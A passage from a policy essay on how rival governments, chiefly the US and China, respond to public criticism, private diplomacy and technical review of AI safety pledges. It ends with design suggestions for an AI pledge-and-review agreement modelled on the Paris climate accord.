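The last column shows the danger. Each government learns from the report that the other has missed its pledge, and a government that takes this as proof that its rival is pulling ahead will see the delay as a greater disadvantage than before. A fair, courteous and accurate report could then lead both sides to abandon the test. To prevent this, the panel can't rely on tone and needs a credible way to show that the two shortfalls are similar and that both governments are correcting them, preferably on the same timetable.

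The same calculation might favor compliance in Washington. If American opinion gave domestic pressure a starting value of 5, the report would raise it to 7. That would bring the reasons to adopt the test to 9, against 7 for refusing, even if Washington doubted Beijing. But a majority in a poll puts little pressure on a president unless voters care enough about AI to change their vote.

### If security decides everything

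Many people who study arms races would call both tables naive. A leader who believes that the loser of the AI race will be at the winner's mercy values a three-month delay at something like 50 units, not 6. Beijing then refuses by 54 to 4 after the publicised accusation and by 51 to 7 after the panel's report, so foreign opinion neither helps nor harms. A state that already uses every chip, power station and engineer it has also can't speed up out of spite.

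Recent events fit this view fairly well. Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown, and attacks seem to have driven Iran's uranium enrichment far more than censure did.

The argument is strongest for whether a state races at all and weaker for how carefully it races. Sharing test methods, reporting accidents and keeping officers in charge of weapons barely slow a state down, so a little criticism could still tip those decisions either way. A government already racing at full speed can also drop safety checks, even when it can't buy more chips. High stakes also make news of a rival's progress more dangerous, so criticism that reveals this progress can matter even when the shame of being criticized doesn't.

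A reasonable guess is that public denunciation rarely changes the speed of the race. It is more likely to make small safety measures harder to agree on, because they start to look like surrender.

### Less public ways to press a government

Leaders who give in to private diplomacy face almost no penalty at home, because nobody there sees them do it. Private diplomacy works best when the critic has something to offer or withhold, as when Washington stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme with threats that drew little attention. It adds no domestic pressure, and a leak can ruin it, as happened with Brazil in 1975. Researchers can't observe most of it, so its reputation is based on the successes that diplomats later choose to describe.

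Technical review has the strongest evidence of being harmless, since Schmidt found no worsening after the UN's periodic reviews, which were randomly timed. For AI, its weakness is that reviewers lack access to the laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised an expert discussion which concluded that no single body could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the work more rigorous, but the findings will be somewhat out of date because they exclude the companies' most current private information, which is where evidence of racing would be.

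The one solid finding in favour of praise is that people in Hornsey's experiments welcomed it equally from outsiders and insiders. Praise may be useful for small steps, such as a government publishing the results of a safety test. Sam Altman suggested a Nobel Prize for a deal on AI safety and no slowdown followed, but that is a single case, and it offered Trump praise for something he didn't want to do. Praise also becomes worthless if friendly governments give it indiscriminately, as they did to Tunisia in 2008.

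Domestic experts can say things that would sound hostile from a foreign government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such warnings from Chinese experts, including one about the long-term risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". MIRI wants an international agreement, which gives it a reason to look for encouraging signs, but these experts do seem able to voice their concerns. In the Israeli experiment, a domestic critic avoided a backlash but didn't persuade many people. Governments can also dismiss domestic critics, as Trump did with the heads of American companies.

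Foreign governments can easily spoil this last option. If an American official quotes a Chinese scientist's warning in a speech about Chinese recklessness, the scientist becomes useful to a rival government and may be punished for it at home. It would be safer to support joint research and let the scientists choose when to speak.

A government that wants its rival to be more careful would sensibly begin with private talks and shared technical work, and save public criticism for a clear breach of the rival's own pledge. But if it stays silent, third countries that would have reacted to a violation may not learn of it, and officials can always claim that the quiet talks are going well.

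### What this means for an AI pledge-and-review agreement

Several writers have proposed an AI version of the Paris climate agreement. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, in Pearls and Irritations, proposes combining regularly updated commitments and mutual pressure with testing and verification borrowed from nuclear agreements, because mutual pressure isn't enough where states distrust each other. The last column of the second scenario supports this, since without verification a report of missed pledges mainly gives a state reason to fear the other side.

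The wording of the pledges matters as much as the reviewing. Reviewers can measure whether a government has kept a promise to test each model above a stated size before anyone uses it. If the promise is only to "develop AI responsibly," they have nothing to measure, and every finding becomes an opinion about the country. The testing promise should cover internal use and require at least a count of military training runs, or the agreement will reward governments for moving work where reviewers can't see it. Armies will resist even a count, and an agreement that leaves them out may be the only one that both governments would sign.

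Reviewers should also be careful in criticizing partly kept pledges, because the Paris experiments suggest that denouncing every shortfall discourages partial effort. A government that can run six of ten promised tests might run none if the report would describe both results in the same words. Reviewers can avoid this by publishing the number of tests run and the reasons for the shortfall.

Unequal duties would give politicians an easy reason for defiance. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that China signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change without having to cut its emissions, because the agreement exempted developing countries, and that this became an issue in American politics. An AI agreement that bound the leading country more tightly than its pursuer would invite the same complaint. One that froze the pursuer in second place would look to Beijing like another form of chip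 controls. Identical duties are easier to defend in both capitals, even though they burden the faster country more.

Finally, the panel, rather than the rivals, should judge each country, and it should publish its findings on both on the same day. The rivals will still need to exchange data, because nobody else has as strong a reason to check it. An agreement can't stop either government from denouncing the other, but it can give other countries and each government's own scientists a better source to quote.
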